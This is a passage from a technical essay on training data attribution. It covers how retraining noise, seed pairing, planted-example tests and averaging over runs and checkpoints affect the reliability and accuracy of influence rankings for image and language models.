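Here $G_q(S)$ is the predicted output for query $q$ after training on subset $S$, and $F_q(S)$ is the expected output over all training seeds. The correlation is computed across subsets, and the LDS is its average over $Q$ queries. Researchers estimate $F_q(S)$ by averaging the outputs of a few retrained models, often five.

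Removing half of the data gives a much stronger signal because many small effects add up. Suppose each example $i$ adds a fixed amount $w_i$ to the output, and these amounts have variance $\sigma_w^2$ across the $n$ training examples. For random subsets that contain a share $\alpha$ of the data, the variance of the output between subsets is about

$$\operatorname{Var}_S(F)\approx\alpha(1-\alpha)\,n\,\sigma_w^2.$$

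With $\alpha=1/2$ this is $n\sigma_w^2/4$. Leaving out one example means $\alpha=1-1/n$, which gives about $\sigma_w^2$. For 50,000 images, the signal from removing half of the data therefore has 12,500 times the variance of the signal from removing one image, or about 112 times the standard deviation. The noise from the training seed probably changes much less. In the experiments of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the LDS dropped sharply at $\alpha=1-1/n$, as expected.

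Removing half of the data can also reveal effects that leave-one-out retraining misses. Karthikeyan and Søgaard describe a case where two neighbouring points hold a decision boundary in place. Removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both moves the boundary completely. About a quarter of random half-sized subsets lack both points, which makes their joint effect easy to see. But the engineer wants to know about a single image, and its effect on a model trained on half the data may differ from its effect on hers.

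### How much noise remains in a retraining target

Training on the same half of the data with another seed still gives a different output. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse analyse this in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For one query, they write the output of a model trained on subset $S$ with seed $\xi$ as

$$f(S,\xi)=F(S)+\varepsilon(S,\xi),$$

where $F(S)$ is the expected output and $\varepsilon$ is training noise with an average of zero. The signal is the variance of $F$ between subsets, $\sigma_F^2$, and the noise variance is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Their noise-to-signal ratio is $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$.

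Averaging $R$ retrainings per subset leaves a noise variance of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. If the retraining seeds are independent of the attribution scores, the noise doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs. It only increases the variance of the outputs, which pulls the Pearson correlation towards zero:

$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

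Adding more subsets doesn't remove this bias. By the same reasoning, two independently retrained sets of targets have a correlation of $1/(1+\lambda/R)$, which is their reliability.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for three combinations of data and model. They trained the image network ResNet-9 from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned BERT to decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2). The table shows the median $\lambda$ over queries, along with the factor by which noise shrinks the correlation and the reliability of targets from a single seed. The last four columns follow from the formulas.

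| Data and model | Median $\lambda$ | Factor, R = 1 | Factor, R = 5 | Factor, R = 20 | Reliability, R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

For the typical CIFAR-10 query, the training seed contributes over three times as much variance as the choice of which half of the images to train on. If two researchers each trained one model per subset, using the same subsets but different seeds, their targets would correlate at only about 0.23. A perfect attribution method would score 0.48 against either set of targets. It would score 0.77 if the targets were averaged over five seeds per subset, and 0.92 with 20 seeds.

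Every method's LDS falls by the same proportion on a given query, so comparing methods on the same targets remains fair. Comparing LDS values across data sets is riskier. Suppose a method has a measured correlation of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 and 0.45 on QNLI, with five seeds each. Dividing by the factors in the table gives corrected values of about 0.52 and 0.46, so the method is more accurate on CIFAR-10.

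Pretrained weights probably help make the targets for BERT and GPT-2 more reproducible, but the tasks, outputs and data sets also differ. The GPT-2 experiment has another advantage because it uses the same seeds for every subset. A seed that raises the output equally on all subsets therefore doesn't affect the correlation, and Vary and colleagues remove this shared effect before estimating $\lambda$.

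The CIFAR-10 figure also gives a rough estimate of the noise in leave-one-out effects. If the effects of the images added up and the training noise stayed the same, $\lambda$ would be 12,500 times as large, or about 43,000. The engineer would need that many independent retrainings per image before two rankings of the true effects correlated at 0.5. Real effects don't simply add up, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it makes near-zero correlations unsurprising.

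### Correcting for the noise

Researchers can measure the training noise and subtract it instead of averaging it away. Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each subset. They calculate the variance between the seeds of each subset, average it over all subsets to get $\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and subtract the part that remains after averaging:

$$\hat\sigma_F^2=\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_S(\bar f_R)-\hat\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R.$$

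They then calculate the correlation using $\hat\sigma_F$ instead of the observed standard deviation. Suppose outputs averaged over two seeds have a variance of 2.7 between subsets, and the variance between seeds is 3.4. Averaging over two seeds halves the seed variance to 1.7, which leaves a signal variance of $2.7-1.7=1.0$. A measured correlation of 0.30 then becomes $0.30\times\sqrt{2.7}=0.49$. Charles Spearman proposed this kind of correction for measurement errors in general in 1904.

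The correction saves retrainings because extra seeds leave less computing time for extra subsets. With plain averaging, the guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of retrainings, even with the best choice of $R$, so halving the error takes eight times as many retrainings. The correction makes the error shrink with the square root instead, so halving it takes four times as many.

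Vary and colleagues tested this on large banks of retrained models, including 12,000 for CIFAR-10. With two seeds per subset, their correction estimated the usual five-seed LDS as accurately as plain averaging did, using about 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. On CIFAR-10, the corrected two-seed estimate also removed much of the bias that remains in an uncorrected 20-seed estimate. As a safeguard, they never let the estimated signal variance fall below a quarter of the observed variance. This limits the correction, so with two seeds some bias can remain for queries with $\lambda$ above 6.

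A separate bias is that the Spearman correlation tends to come out too low when there are few subsets. If the two quantities are normally distributed and the true value is 0.50, ten subsets give 0.46 on average. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a formula from 1948. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the formula gave the same accuracy as 96 without it.

Both corrections improve estimates of an attribution method's accuracy, but the retrained outputs are as noisy as before. An engineer who wants to know how much her photograph depends on a particular group of images still has to average over more seeds.

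### Removing clusters of faces

In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of similar images have larger and more reproducible effects than random subsets. They used image generators that turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. They sorted 28,000 photographs of celebrities into 12 clusters by appearance and retrained the generator without one cluster at a time, using five seeds per cluster. They then generated pictures from the same starting noise with the full model and each reduced model, and measured a cluster's effect as the distance between the two pictures.

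The effects were still difficult to reproduce. For 512 generated pictures, targets from two seeds agreed on the most influential cluster 25% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected by chance. Their rankings of all 12 clusters had a Spearman correlation of about 0.15. Briq and colleagues therefore averaged the effects over five seeds and compared several attribution methods with both the single-seed and the averaged targets. Two of the methods choose the cluster whose centre looks most like the generated picture according to a pretrained image network, which is CLIP for one method and DINOv2 for the other. Another method, closed-form mass, uses a formula for how strongly each training image would pull on the generator at every step.

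| Method | One seed: correct top cluster / Spearman | Five seeds: correct top cluster / Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 25.0% / 0.13 | 33.3% / 0.29 |
| CLIP centre | 27.9% / 0.18 | 42.9% / 0.32 |
| Closed-form mass | 29.5% / 0.23 | 48.4% / 0.37 |
| DINOv2 centre | 32.2% / 0.22 | 51.6% / 0.37 |

The methods didn't change between the two columns. A reliability of 0.15 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 5.7, for which the attenuation formula predicts that correlations will be 1.77 times as high with five seeds. In the experiment, they were 1.6 to 2.2 times as high. Less noise in the targets can therefore explain most of the apparent improvement. The five-seed targets are still far from exact, with a reliability of about 0.47 by the same calculation.

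Single-seed targets also exaggerate the effect of the winning cluster. Its average distance was 0.80 with one seed but 0.72 with five. The largest of 12 noisy measurements is usually too high, because a cluster often wins partly by luck. A randomly chosen cluster had a distance of about 0.59 with one seed and 0.58 with five, so the winning cluster's lead over a random one shrank by about a third.

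Much of the 0.59 distance may come from retraining alone rather than from removing the cluster. Two generators trained on the same photographs with different seeds would also produce different pictures from the same starting noise, and Briq and colleagues don't report how far apart those pictures would be.

### When does reusing the seed help?

Another way to reduce the noise is to give the complete and reduced models the same seed. If the outputs of both models have variance $\sigma^2$ between seeds and correlate at $r$ within a seed, the difference between them has the variance

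$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)=2\sigma^2(1-r).$$

With independent seeds, $r$ is 0. At $r=0.99$, the variance is 100 times smaller, so the earlier example would need eight runs on each side instead of 800. If training destroys the similarity between the two models, $r$ falls towards 0 and pairing no longer reduces the variance.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, used paired seeds to measure leave-one-out effects in GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. From 1,024 Wikipedia passages, they randomly chose 50 to remove. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 more, each without one of the chosen passages, which made 2,550 runs. Models with the same seed shared their initial weights, data order and batches, except that the removed passage's batch had seven passages instead of eight. They also switched off dropout and made the calculations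 deterministic.

Li and colleagues then averaged the measured effects over the seeds and compared them with the estimates from two versions of influence functions. For each of 487 queries, they calculated the Spearman correlation over the 50 passages. The correlation averaged 0.397 for their own method, LoRIF, and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the gradients in a different compressed form. Pure noise would give a correlation near zero, so the averaged effects contain a signal.

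The 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, are probably too narrow because Li and colleagues resampled only the queries, although all queries share the same 2,550 models and the same 50 removed passages. They also computed the attribution scores on the same complete models that they used to measure the effects. If a seed affects the scores and the measured effects in the same way, the correlation could be higher than with independent seeds.

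Three paired seeds may be enough to tell two rankings apart when more data is removed. In a second experiment with ten queries, Li and colleagues removed the highest-ranked passages from a corpus of 232,585. Removing 128 passages raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by 0.87 for LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 for LoGRA's, a difference too small to separate them. Removing 25% of the corpus raised it by 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGRA, and the 95% interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.86, just excludes zero. Part of both increases comes from shorter training, since a smaller corpus means fewer steps.

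Pairing probably works best for short fine-tuning runs with small learning rates, because the two models have little chance to diverge. The batches also have to match. If the software closes the gap left by a missing image, every later image moves up one place and they no longer do. Schioppa and colleagues found that small differences in the weights grew exponentially even with identical batches, so the shared seed may eventually stop mattering in a long run from random weights.

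Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments show another limit of pairing. Their complete and reduced networks started from the same weights, but the rankings still hardly agreed between seeds. Subtracting the complete network's loss couldn't have improved this agreement, because within one seed it shifts all effects by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Either the reduced networks had drifted apart unpredictably, or the images really did have different effects in different runs.

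Pairing can't distinguish between these two explanations. If the calculations are deterministic, repeating a paired comparison with the same seed gives exactly the same effect, but another seed may give a different one. The engineer therefore needs several paired seeds. She can use the first few pairs to estimate $r$ and the spread of the effects between seeds, and from these work out roughly how many more runs she needs.

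## Does a reproducible ranking find the examples that matter?

The engineer could get a perfectly reproducible list by leaving the network out of the calculation. If she ranked her 50,000 training images by how closely their pixels match the photograph, retraining with a new seed would not change the ranking. But the ranking would measure how similar the images are to the photograph, not what the network learned from them. Similarly, someone tracing a language model's answer could rank documents by the words they share with the answer, but the model might have learned it from other documents.

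### How reliability limits accuracy

Suppose that training example $i$ has the score

$$a_i(s)=u_i+e_i(s)$$

in run $s$. Here $u_i$ is its average score over all possible runs, and $e_i(s)$ is noise that is independent between runs. Let $t_i$ be the true effect of removing the example, also averaged over seeds. Two runs have only $u$ in common, so the reliability of the scores is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(u)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

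If the noise is unrelated to the true effects, it weakens the correlation in the same way as noise in the retraining targets. The accuracy of a single run's scores is therefore

$$\operatorname{corr}(a,t)=\operatorname{corr}(u,t)\,\sqrt r\;\le\;\sqrt r .$$

Checkpoint TracIn's scores on MNIST had a correlation of 0.81 between runs, so their correlation with the average true effects can't exceed $\sqrt{0.81}=0.90$. For influence functions on the same images, a reliability of 0.01 gives a ceiling of 0.10. Accuracy can be anywhere below the ceiling, because $u$ may be almost unrelated to $t$. The gradient cosine's reliability of 0.99 on handwritten letters would allow almost perfect accuracy, but a score that only recorded whether two images had the same label would also be reliable enough to allow it.

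Noise in the retraining targets lowers the highest correlation an experiment can measure to $\sqrt{r\,r_t}$, where $r_t$ is the reliability of the targets. Single-seed targets on CIFAR-10 have an $r_t$ of about 0.23, so scores with a reliability of 0.81 could correlate with them at no more than 0.43. The bound applies only to effects averaged over seeds, because in a particular run, part of $e_i(s)$ may be a real effect specific to that run rather than noise.

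Even an unreliable ranking can be useful for choosing a large group of examples. If scores $a$ and effects $t$ are jointly normal, the examples in a top list have on average $\operatorname{corr}(a,t)$ times the effect of those in an equally long list ranked by $t$ itself. At a reliability of 0.5, the top 10% lists of two runs share only about 32% of their examples. If the effects of individual examples add up, removing either list could still have up to 71% of the largest effect possible for a group that size.

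### Rankings that repeat because of surface features

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested what makes two gradients similar in a language model. They rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four-option multiple choice, and structured data. They compared the gradients of 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting data sets and corrected the cosines for noise with the same square-root formula. Across eight models, the cosine was about 0.4 for different tasks in similar formats and about zero for the same task in two different kinds of format.

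Kim and colleagues also examined the training examples that LESS selected for three benchmarks, using three seeds for each. Examples with single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selections for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the full data, and worked solutions were 2.4 times as common in the selections for a benchmark that requires step-by-step reasoning. The pattern was the same with all three seeds, so at least part of what repeats in LESS's selections is the answer format. Someone who took the selected examples as the source of the model's knowledge could draw the same wrong conclusion from every run. The examples may still help, because training on the right format often raises benchmark scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test this by removing examples and retraining.

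Retraining has shown that the documents most similar to a query are not always the most influential. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues compared BM25 with TRAK on a collection that marks the documents containing each fact. BM25 found far more of the marked documents, but retraining without TRAK's top documents lowered the model's accuracy more. A document can matter without stating the fact, for instance by teaching the model that questions about a birthplace should be answered with the name of a town.

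Text similarity does contain some information about causes, though. *Rewriting History* (2025) used BM25 and DPR, a neural search method, to find documents about particular facts, then replaced those documents in the training data. The models learned the facts less well, especially when BM25 had chosen the documents, but still performed well above the baseline, so the searches had found only some of the documents responsible.

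Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from a separate model, or shared words. Agreement between these four groups was consistently low across models. Two rankings that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. So on a task where all four groups disagree strongly, at most one can be highly accurate, even though the rankings based on shared words or a separate model are identical each time the model is retrained.

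### Planted and mislabelled examples

Researchers can check rankings against training examples planted for a known purpose. Karthikeyan and Søgaard added a small mark to 100 MNIST training images of zeros and labelled them as ones. They put the same mark on 100 test images of zeros, which the planted images should cause the networks to misread as ones. They did the same with the letters A and B from CoMNIST. For every method, they averaged the scores over 20 networks and compared the mean score of the planted images with the means for clean images of each class.

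Every method tested passed on MNIST, but only the two forms of TracIn and the gradient cosine passed on CoMNIST. Representer points and the gradient dot product failed there, although their top lists were among the most reproducible on these letters, with overlaps of 62% and 65%. Ideal TracIn passed with an overlap of 23%. These overlaps come from single runs on clean data, so they are only a rough guide to averaged scores on poisoned data. Still, anyone who chose the method with the highest overlap would have chosen one that failed. The paper's introduction lists the gradient cosine among the failures, but its results section lists it among the successes.

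Influence functions, representer points and the gradient dot product may have failed because their formulas use only the finished network and give little weight to images that it already classifies with confidence. If the networks had learned the marked letters thoroughly, the gradients of those letters would be close to zero. Checkpoint TracIn also uses earlier stages of training, when the network was still learning the letters, and the gradient cosine ignores the length of the gradient. Karthikeyan and Søgaard did not test this explanation, but such an error would recur in every run, so it would not lower the overlap.

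Their criterion is also lenient. A few planted images with very high scores can raise the mean even if most of the others do not rank near the top. A simple search for images with the same mark would also pass the test without using the network.

Panda and colleagues mislabeled 20% of their MNIST images, ranked the images by self-influence, and measured recall, the share of the mislabeled images found by a given depth in the ranking. On average, f-INE's recall was only 0.05% higher than TracIn's, although f-INE's selected sets were far more consistent between runs. Its recall was 3.83% higher than that of influence functions and 13.85% higher than TRAK's. TRAK therefore found fewer mislabeled images than influence functions did, although TRAK's sets were more consistent.

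On CIFAR-10, TRAK did better than influence functions. f-INE led TRAK by 10.21% and influence functions by 14.04%, while TracIn again came close to f-INE. Ranking the methods by consistency would have put TRAK and influence functions in the right order on one data set and the wrong order on the other. This comparison is also rough, because Panda and colleagues measured consistency in a separate experiment on part of MNIST.

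Their language model experiment better supports the idea that consistent rankings find the examples that matter. f-INE placed over 60% of the planted texts about Joe Biden in the top 20% of its ranking, while LESS, whose scores varied more between seeds, placed 44% there. Panda and colleagues attribute the difference to texts whose gradients match the query strongly at a few checkpoints but hardly at all on average, which LESS can miss and f-INE can detect. f-INE's higher recall may therefore come from its sensitivity to these rare matches rather than from its lower variation between seeds.

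### Why success with planted examples may not carry over

Planted texts and wrong labels have unusually large effects. The full set of planted texts raised the share of negative answers by 40% for questions about Joe Biden and 60% for questions about abortion. Removing one ordinary image usually has a smaller effect than changing the seed, so a method can find planted or mislabeled examples and still fail to rank ordinary images. For the ordinary Wikipedia passages that Li and colleagues removed, the correlation between scores and effects was only about 0.4.

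A method can also find planted examples for reasons unrelated to the behaviour they teach. The planted answers in Nautiyal's reinforcement learning experiments had a real effect. In an earlier, similar setup, the share of test prompts that produced the invented word fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points for three seeds after retraining without them. Removing an equal number of other answers had no effect.

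In the main experiment, Nautiyal gave every answer the attribution score of its training step. On all three seeds, 38% to 42% of the top-ranked answers were planted ones, compared with about 9% by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient length alone, with no reference to the invented word, did at least as well on two of the three seeds.

The planted rewards explain this. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model generates answers in groups and learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. The planted rewards made rewards differ within groups during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. As a result, long gradients marked the steps in which the model was learning anything. Within those steps, every method stayed within about three percentage points of chance, as did a random ranking. The apparent success was reproducible but provided little evidence about which answers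 had taught the model the word.

### Removing the highest-ranked tasks

*From Behavior to Provenance* tests its rankings by removing synthetic tasks and retraining from scratch with the same number of updates. Performance is the mean ROC-AUC over the 22 real data sets. For two classes, ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the top 5% of tasks according to influence functions lowered the mean ROC-AUC by 0.013. Random removal lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003.

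The table compares the four methods. The second column shows the fall in performance after removing the top 10% of training examples, and the third compares this with random removal. The last column gives a similar comparison for tasks that contain a shortcut, meaning a misleading clue, and uses test data with the same clue.

| Method | Fall after removing the top 10% | Difference from random removal | Difference among shortcut tasks |
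|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Representation similarity | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.002 |

The methods rank in the same order here as they do by stability, where influence functions led with 0.85. This is the best evidence in these experiments that reproducible rankings are also more accurate. But with only four methods, two unrelated orders would match by chance one time in 24. TracIn and TRAK also beat random removal in the third column only by margins well within the variation between random removals.

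Representation similarity had a stability of 0.70, which would allow an accuracy of up to about 0.84. Yet removing the tasks it ranked highest slightly improved performance, so it did worse than choosing at random. Although it was the least stable of the four methods, instability alone can't explain this, because a ranking that was pure noise would do as well as random removal on average.

Inspecting the tasks in a list does not reliably show what removing them would do. Shortcut tasks were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole training set, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. TracIn's list therefore looked more relevant to the shortcut, but removing its top shortcut tasks did less damage than removing those ranked highest by influence functions.

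### Testing one run's list in new runs

The retraining runs in *From Behavior to Provenance* used matched seeds, so they don't show whether a list from one run works in another. To test this, the engineer would take the top $k$ images from run A as a set $T$, then train networks with $R$ new seeds, once on all the data and once without $T$. The average effect on her photograph is

$$E(T)=\frac1R\sum_{s=1}^{R}\bigl[L(q;\theta_{-T}(s))-L(q;\theta(s))\bigr].$$

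She would repeat this with random sets of $k$ images, and with sets of lower-ranked images that look as similar to the photograph as those in $T$. If $T$ has a larger effect than both, the ranking identifies influential images that a search for similar pictures would have missed, and their influence extends beyond run A. If $T$ only beats the random sets, similarity may be enough to explain the result.

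$T$ could pass this test even if it shared few examples with the lists from other runs, just as one model's ranking in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* was useful for changing other models.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* comes close to this design for language models. It removes the same number of documents for every method, retrains with new seeds, and compares the results with models retrained on all the data. That comparison is needed because the facts were chosen from one seed's model, which answers all of them, while a model retrained with a new seed answers only about 86%. If accuracy after a removal were 70%, comparing it with the original 100% would suggest that the removal lowered accuracy by 30 points, when the actual effect was only about 16.

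Removing equal numbers of documents also makes a difference. Taking the top 500 documents for each fact would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 in total, depending on how much each method's lists overlap.

With 11,522 documents removed, computing the scores for the negative log-odds of the correct answer instead of the usual loss increased the damage by 32 points for TRAK, 16 for the gradient dot product and 15 for EK-FAC, a version of influence functions with an approximate Hessian. The log-odds keep changing when a model is already confident, so the gradients don't vanish for well-learned facts. These results cover thousands of documents and many facts at once, so the engineer can't use them to determine whether ten images explain one photograph.

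*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) removes the 2% of training images ranked most influential for each of 20 generated pictures, retrains the image generator from scratch, and compares the result with random removal. It repeats this six times with different initial weights. The 20 lists together can cover up to 40% of the data, but independent random lists would cover about 33% because some images would appear more than once. A method whose lists overlap more removes fewer images, which could make it look less effective than it is.

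*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares its method with a similarity control. In one example, the generator still produced a car when retrained without random images or without the images most similar according to CLIP, but produced something closer to a horse when retrained without the images the method chose. This is a single picture, and the retrained generators all used the same seed.

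Other studies retrain repeatedly and use random removal as the control. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) does this for an artwork generator and reports that removing highly ranked images changes the retrained models systematically. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) removes the top-ranked 2% to 10% of classifiers' training data and retrains with several seeds. This lowered accuracy, whereas random removal had more erratic effects and sometimes raised it.

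*Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) uses models that estimate people's ages from medical measurements, and the aim is to make the estimates differ more between sick and healthy people. It trains ten seeds in each of four conditions. Removing training examples based on their influence scores increased the difference between the two groups more than removing random examples did, at every removal level and in all four conditions. But each seed had its own scores, so each list of examples to remove was probably tested with the seed that produced it.

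The complete test would be feasible on small networks like those of Karthikeyan and Søgaard. With lists from ten runs, three kinds of removal, 20 new seeds and 20 queries, it would require 12,000 retrained networks, plus 20 trained on all the data. Vary and colleagues trained about as many on CIFAR-10 to study retraining noise.

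## How much does averaging over runs and checkpoints help?

The engineer can train the network several times, score all 50,000 images in each run, and rank them by their average score. This is called an attribution ensemble, and each run is a member.

In the model from the previous section, an image's score in run $s$ is its long-run average $u_i$ plus noise $e_i(s)$. Averaging $E$ independent runs leaves $u_i$ as it is and divides the variance of the noise by $E$, so the average has the reliability

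$$r_E=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{\operatorname{Var}(u)+\operatorname{Var}(e)/E}=\frac{Er}{1+(E-1)r},$$

where $r$ is the reliability of a single run. Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910 for psychological tests, which become more reliable as they get longer. To reach a target reliability $R$, the engineer needs

$$E=\frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

runs. The table rounds this up to whole runs.

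| Reliability of one run | Runs needed for 0.8 | Runs needed for 0.9 | Runs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 496 | 1,116 | 2,356 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 | 171 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

If the influence scores from two runs correlate at 0.5, averaging 20 runs gives a reliability of 0.95. Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured a correlation of 0.008 for influence functions on MNIST. At that level, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 500 runs.

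Reproducing a short list of the most influential images takes more runs than the reliability suggests. If scores are normally distributed and a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the top-ten lists from two single runs share 3% of their images on average when there are 50,000 images to choose from. Averaging nine runs for each list raises the overlap to 39%, and averaging 99 runs raises it to 79%.

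### Two sets of 20 networks

Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested averaging on their handwritten digits and letters. They trained two sets of 20 networks with different initial weights and data orders, averaged each method's scores within each set, and compared the two averages for every query. In the tables, "one run" means a comparison between two single networks, and "20 runs" means the comparison between the two averages. The predictions come from the formula for $r_E$.

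| MNIST | Top-10% overlap, one run | Top-10% overlap, 20 runs | Pearson, one run | Pearson, predicted for 20 runs | Pearson, measured for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 17% | 26% | 0.238 | 0.862 | 0.595 |
| Influence functions | 29% | 29% | 0.008 | 0.139 | 0.005 |
| Ideal TracIn | 22% | 19% | 0.411 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 62% | 82% | 0.811 | 0.988 | 0.939 |
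| Representer points | 68% | 93% | 0.896 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Gradient dot product | 58% | 87% | 0.759 | 0.984 | 0.960 |
| Gradient cosine | 62% | 89% | 0.929 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

| CoMNIST | Top-10% overlap, one run | Top-10% overlap, 20 runs | Pearson, one run | Pearson, predicted for 20 runs | Pearson, measured for 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 10% | 10% | 0.004 | 0.074 | 0.007 |
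| Influence functions | 25% | 27% | 0.001 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Ideal TracIn | 23% | 38% | 0.241 | 0.864 | 0.820 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 61% | 83% | 0.710 | 0.980 | 0.944 |
| Representer points | 62% | 83% | 0.500 | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Gradient dot product | 65% | 78% | 0.532 | 0.958 | 0.865 |
| Gradient cosine | 35% | 62% | 0.988 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Averaging makes the top lists much more stable for the last four methods. With representer points averaged over 20 networks, about 93 of the top 100 digits are also on the list from the other 20 networks, compared with 68 when each list comes from a single network.

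The gradient cosine's Pearson correlation on letters was already 0.988 for single networks, so averaging could hardly raise it, but it still raised the overlap from 35% to 62%. If the labels produce most of that correlation, averaging helps here by reducing the noise within each class.

Ideal TracIn is an exception, because on digits its correlation rose with averaging but its overlap fell slightly. The overlap may have fallen because the method gives extra credit to the images a network sees first. If the first five images of each run receive very large scores, 20 runs produce up to 100 such images, enough to fill the top-100 list. The other 20 networks saw different images first, so their list could be filled with different images.

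### Why the gain can fall short of the formula

The formula is almost exact for representer points and the gradient cosine. For checkpoint TracIn on MNIST, it predicts 0.99, but the measured value is 0.94, which the formula would give for only four runs. For the leave-one-out effects, it predicts 0.86, but the measured value is 0.60, about what the formula would give for five runs.

Part of the gap probably comes from averaging over queries that differ in reliability. The same may be true for the Spearman correlations of the leave-one-out effects. Suppose checkpoint TracIn's scores had a single-run reliability of 0.863 for 188 of the 200 queries and zero for the other 12. The average reliability would be 0.81 for single runs and 0.93 for scores averaged over 20 runs, close to both measured values. For the leave-one-out effects, a single-run reliability of 0.37 for 130 queries and zero for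 the other 70 would give averages of 0.24 and 0.60.

Runs can also differ in scale. If one of 20 networks has scores ten times as large as the others, it dominates the average. For runs with scales $w_s$, the effective number of runs is

$$E_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_s w_s\right)^2}{\sum_s w_s^2},$$

which is only about seven in this example. A correlation between two single runs ignores scale, so it gives no warning of this problem. Gradients are longer in some networks than in others, which could reduce the gain for TracIn and the gradient dot product. The gradient cosine divides the lengths out, and its results do match the formula. But so do those of representer points, which have no such correction. Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared only one pair of 20-network averages, so chance may also play a part.

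Averaging over 20 runs did not improve influence functions, possibly because of their weights, $1/(\lambda_j+\delta)$. If the denominator can be close to zero, whether positive or negative, the weights can become so large that their variance is infinite. The noise in the average then no longer shrinks in proportion to $1/E$, because the run with the denominator closest to zero can outweigh the other 19.

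Random changes of sign between runs would leave a similar pattern even after averaging. Images with large gradients would still tend to have averages further from zero than other images, but their signs would be random. In either case, more damping is likely to help more than extra runs.

### Why checkpoints of one run add less

Park and colleagues suggest using saved checkpoints as a substitute for new runs, since they require no further training. Karthikeyan and Søgaard point out that checkpoint TracIn is already a weighted average of gradient dot products from one run.

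The difficulty is that checkpoints of the same run share many of their errors. Let the noise in an image's score have variance $\sigma^2$ at each checkpoint, and let it correlate at $\rho$ between any two checkpoints of the run. The sum over $C$ checkpoints contains $C$ variances and $C(C-1)$ covariances, so the average has the noise variance

$$\frac{C\sigma^2+C(C-1)\rho\sigma^2}{C^2}=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{C}.$$

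More checkpoints shrink only the last term, so the variance can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, which is the variance from averaging $1/\rho$ independent runs. With $\rho=0.5$, even an unlimited number of checkpoints reduces the variance only as much as two independent runs would. If the engineer trains $E$ runs and uses $C$ checkpoints from each, the whole expression is divided by $E$, so adding runs lowers this limit too.

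In the handwriting experiments on MNIST, moving from the final network's gradient dot product to checkpoint TracIn raised the correlation between runs from 0.76 to 0.81, as much as averaging over 1.4 independent runs would. On CoMNIST the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.71, as much as averaging over about two runs would, but the top-10% overlap fell from 65% to 61%. The comparison is rough because checkpoint TracIn also measures influence at earlier checkpoints, when the network is less trained, and this changes $u_i$ as well as the noise.

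In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) directly compared checkpoints with new runs. They trained a small network on 5,000 MNIST images, computed TRAK scores, and measured the scores' accuracy by LDS.

| Members of the ensemble | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New runs | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.122 | 0.170 | 0.188 |

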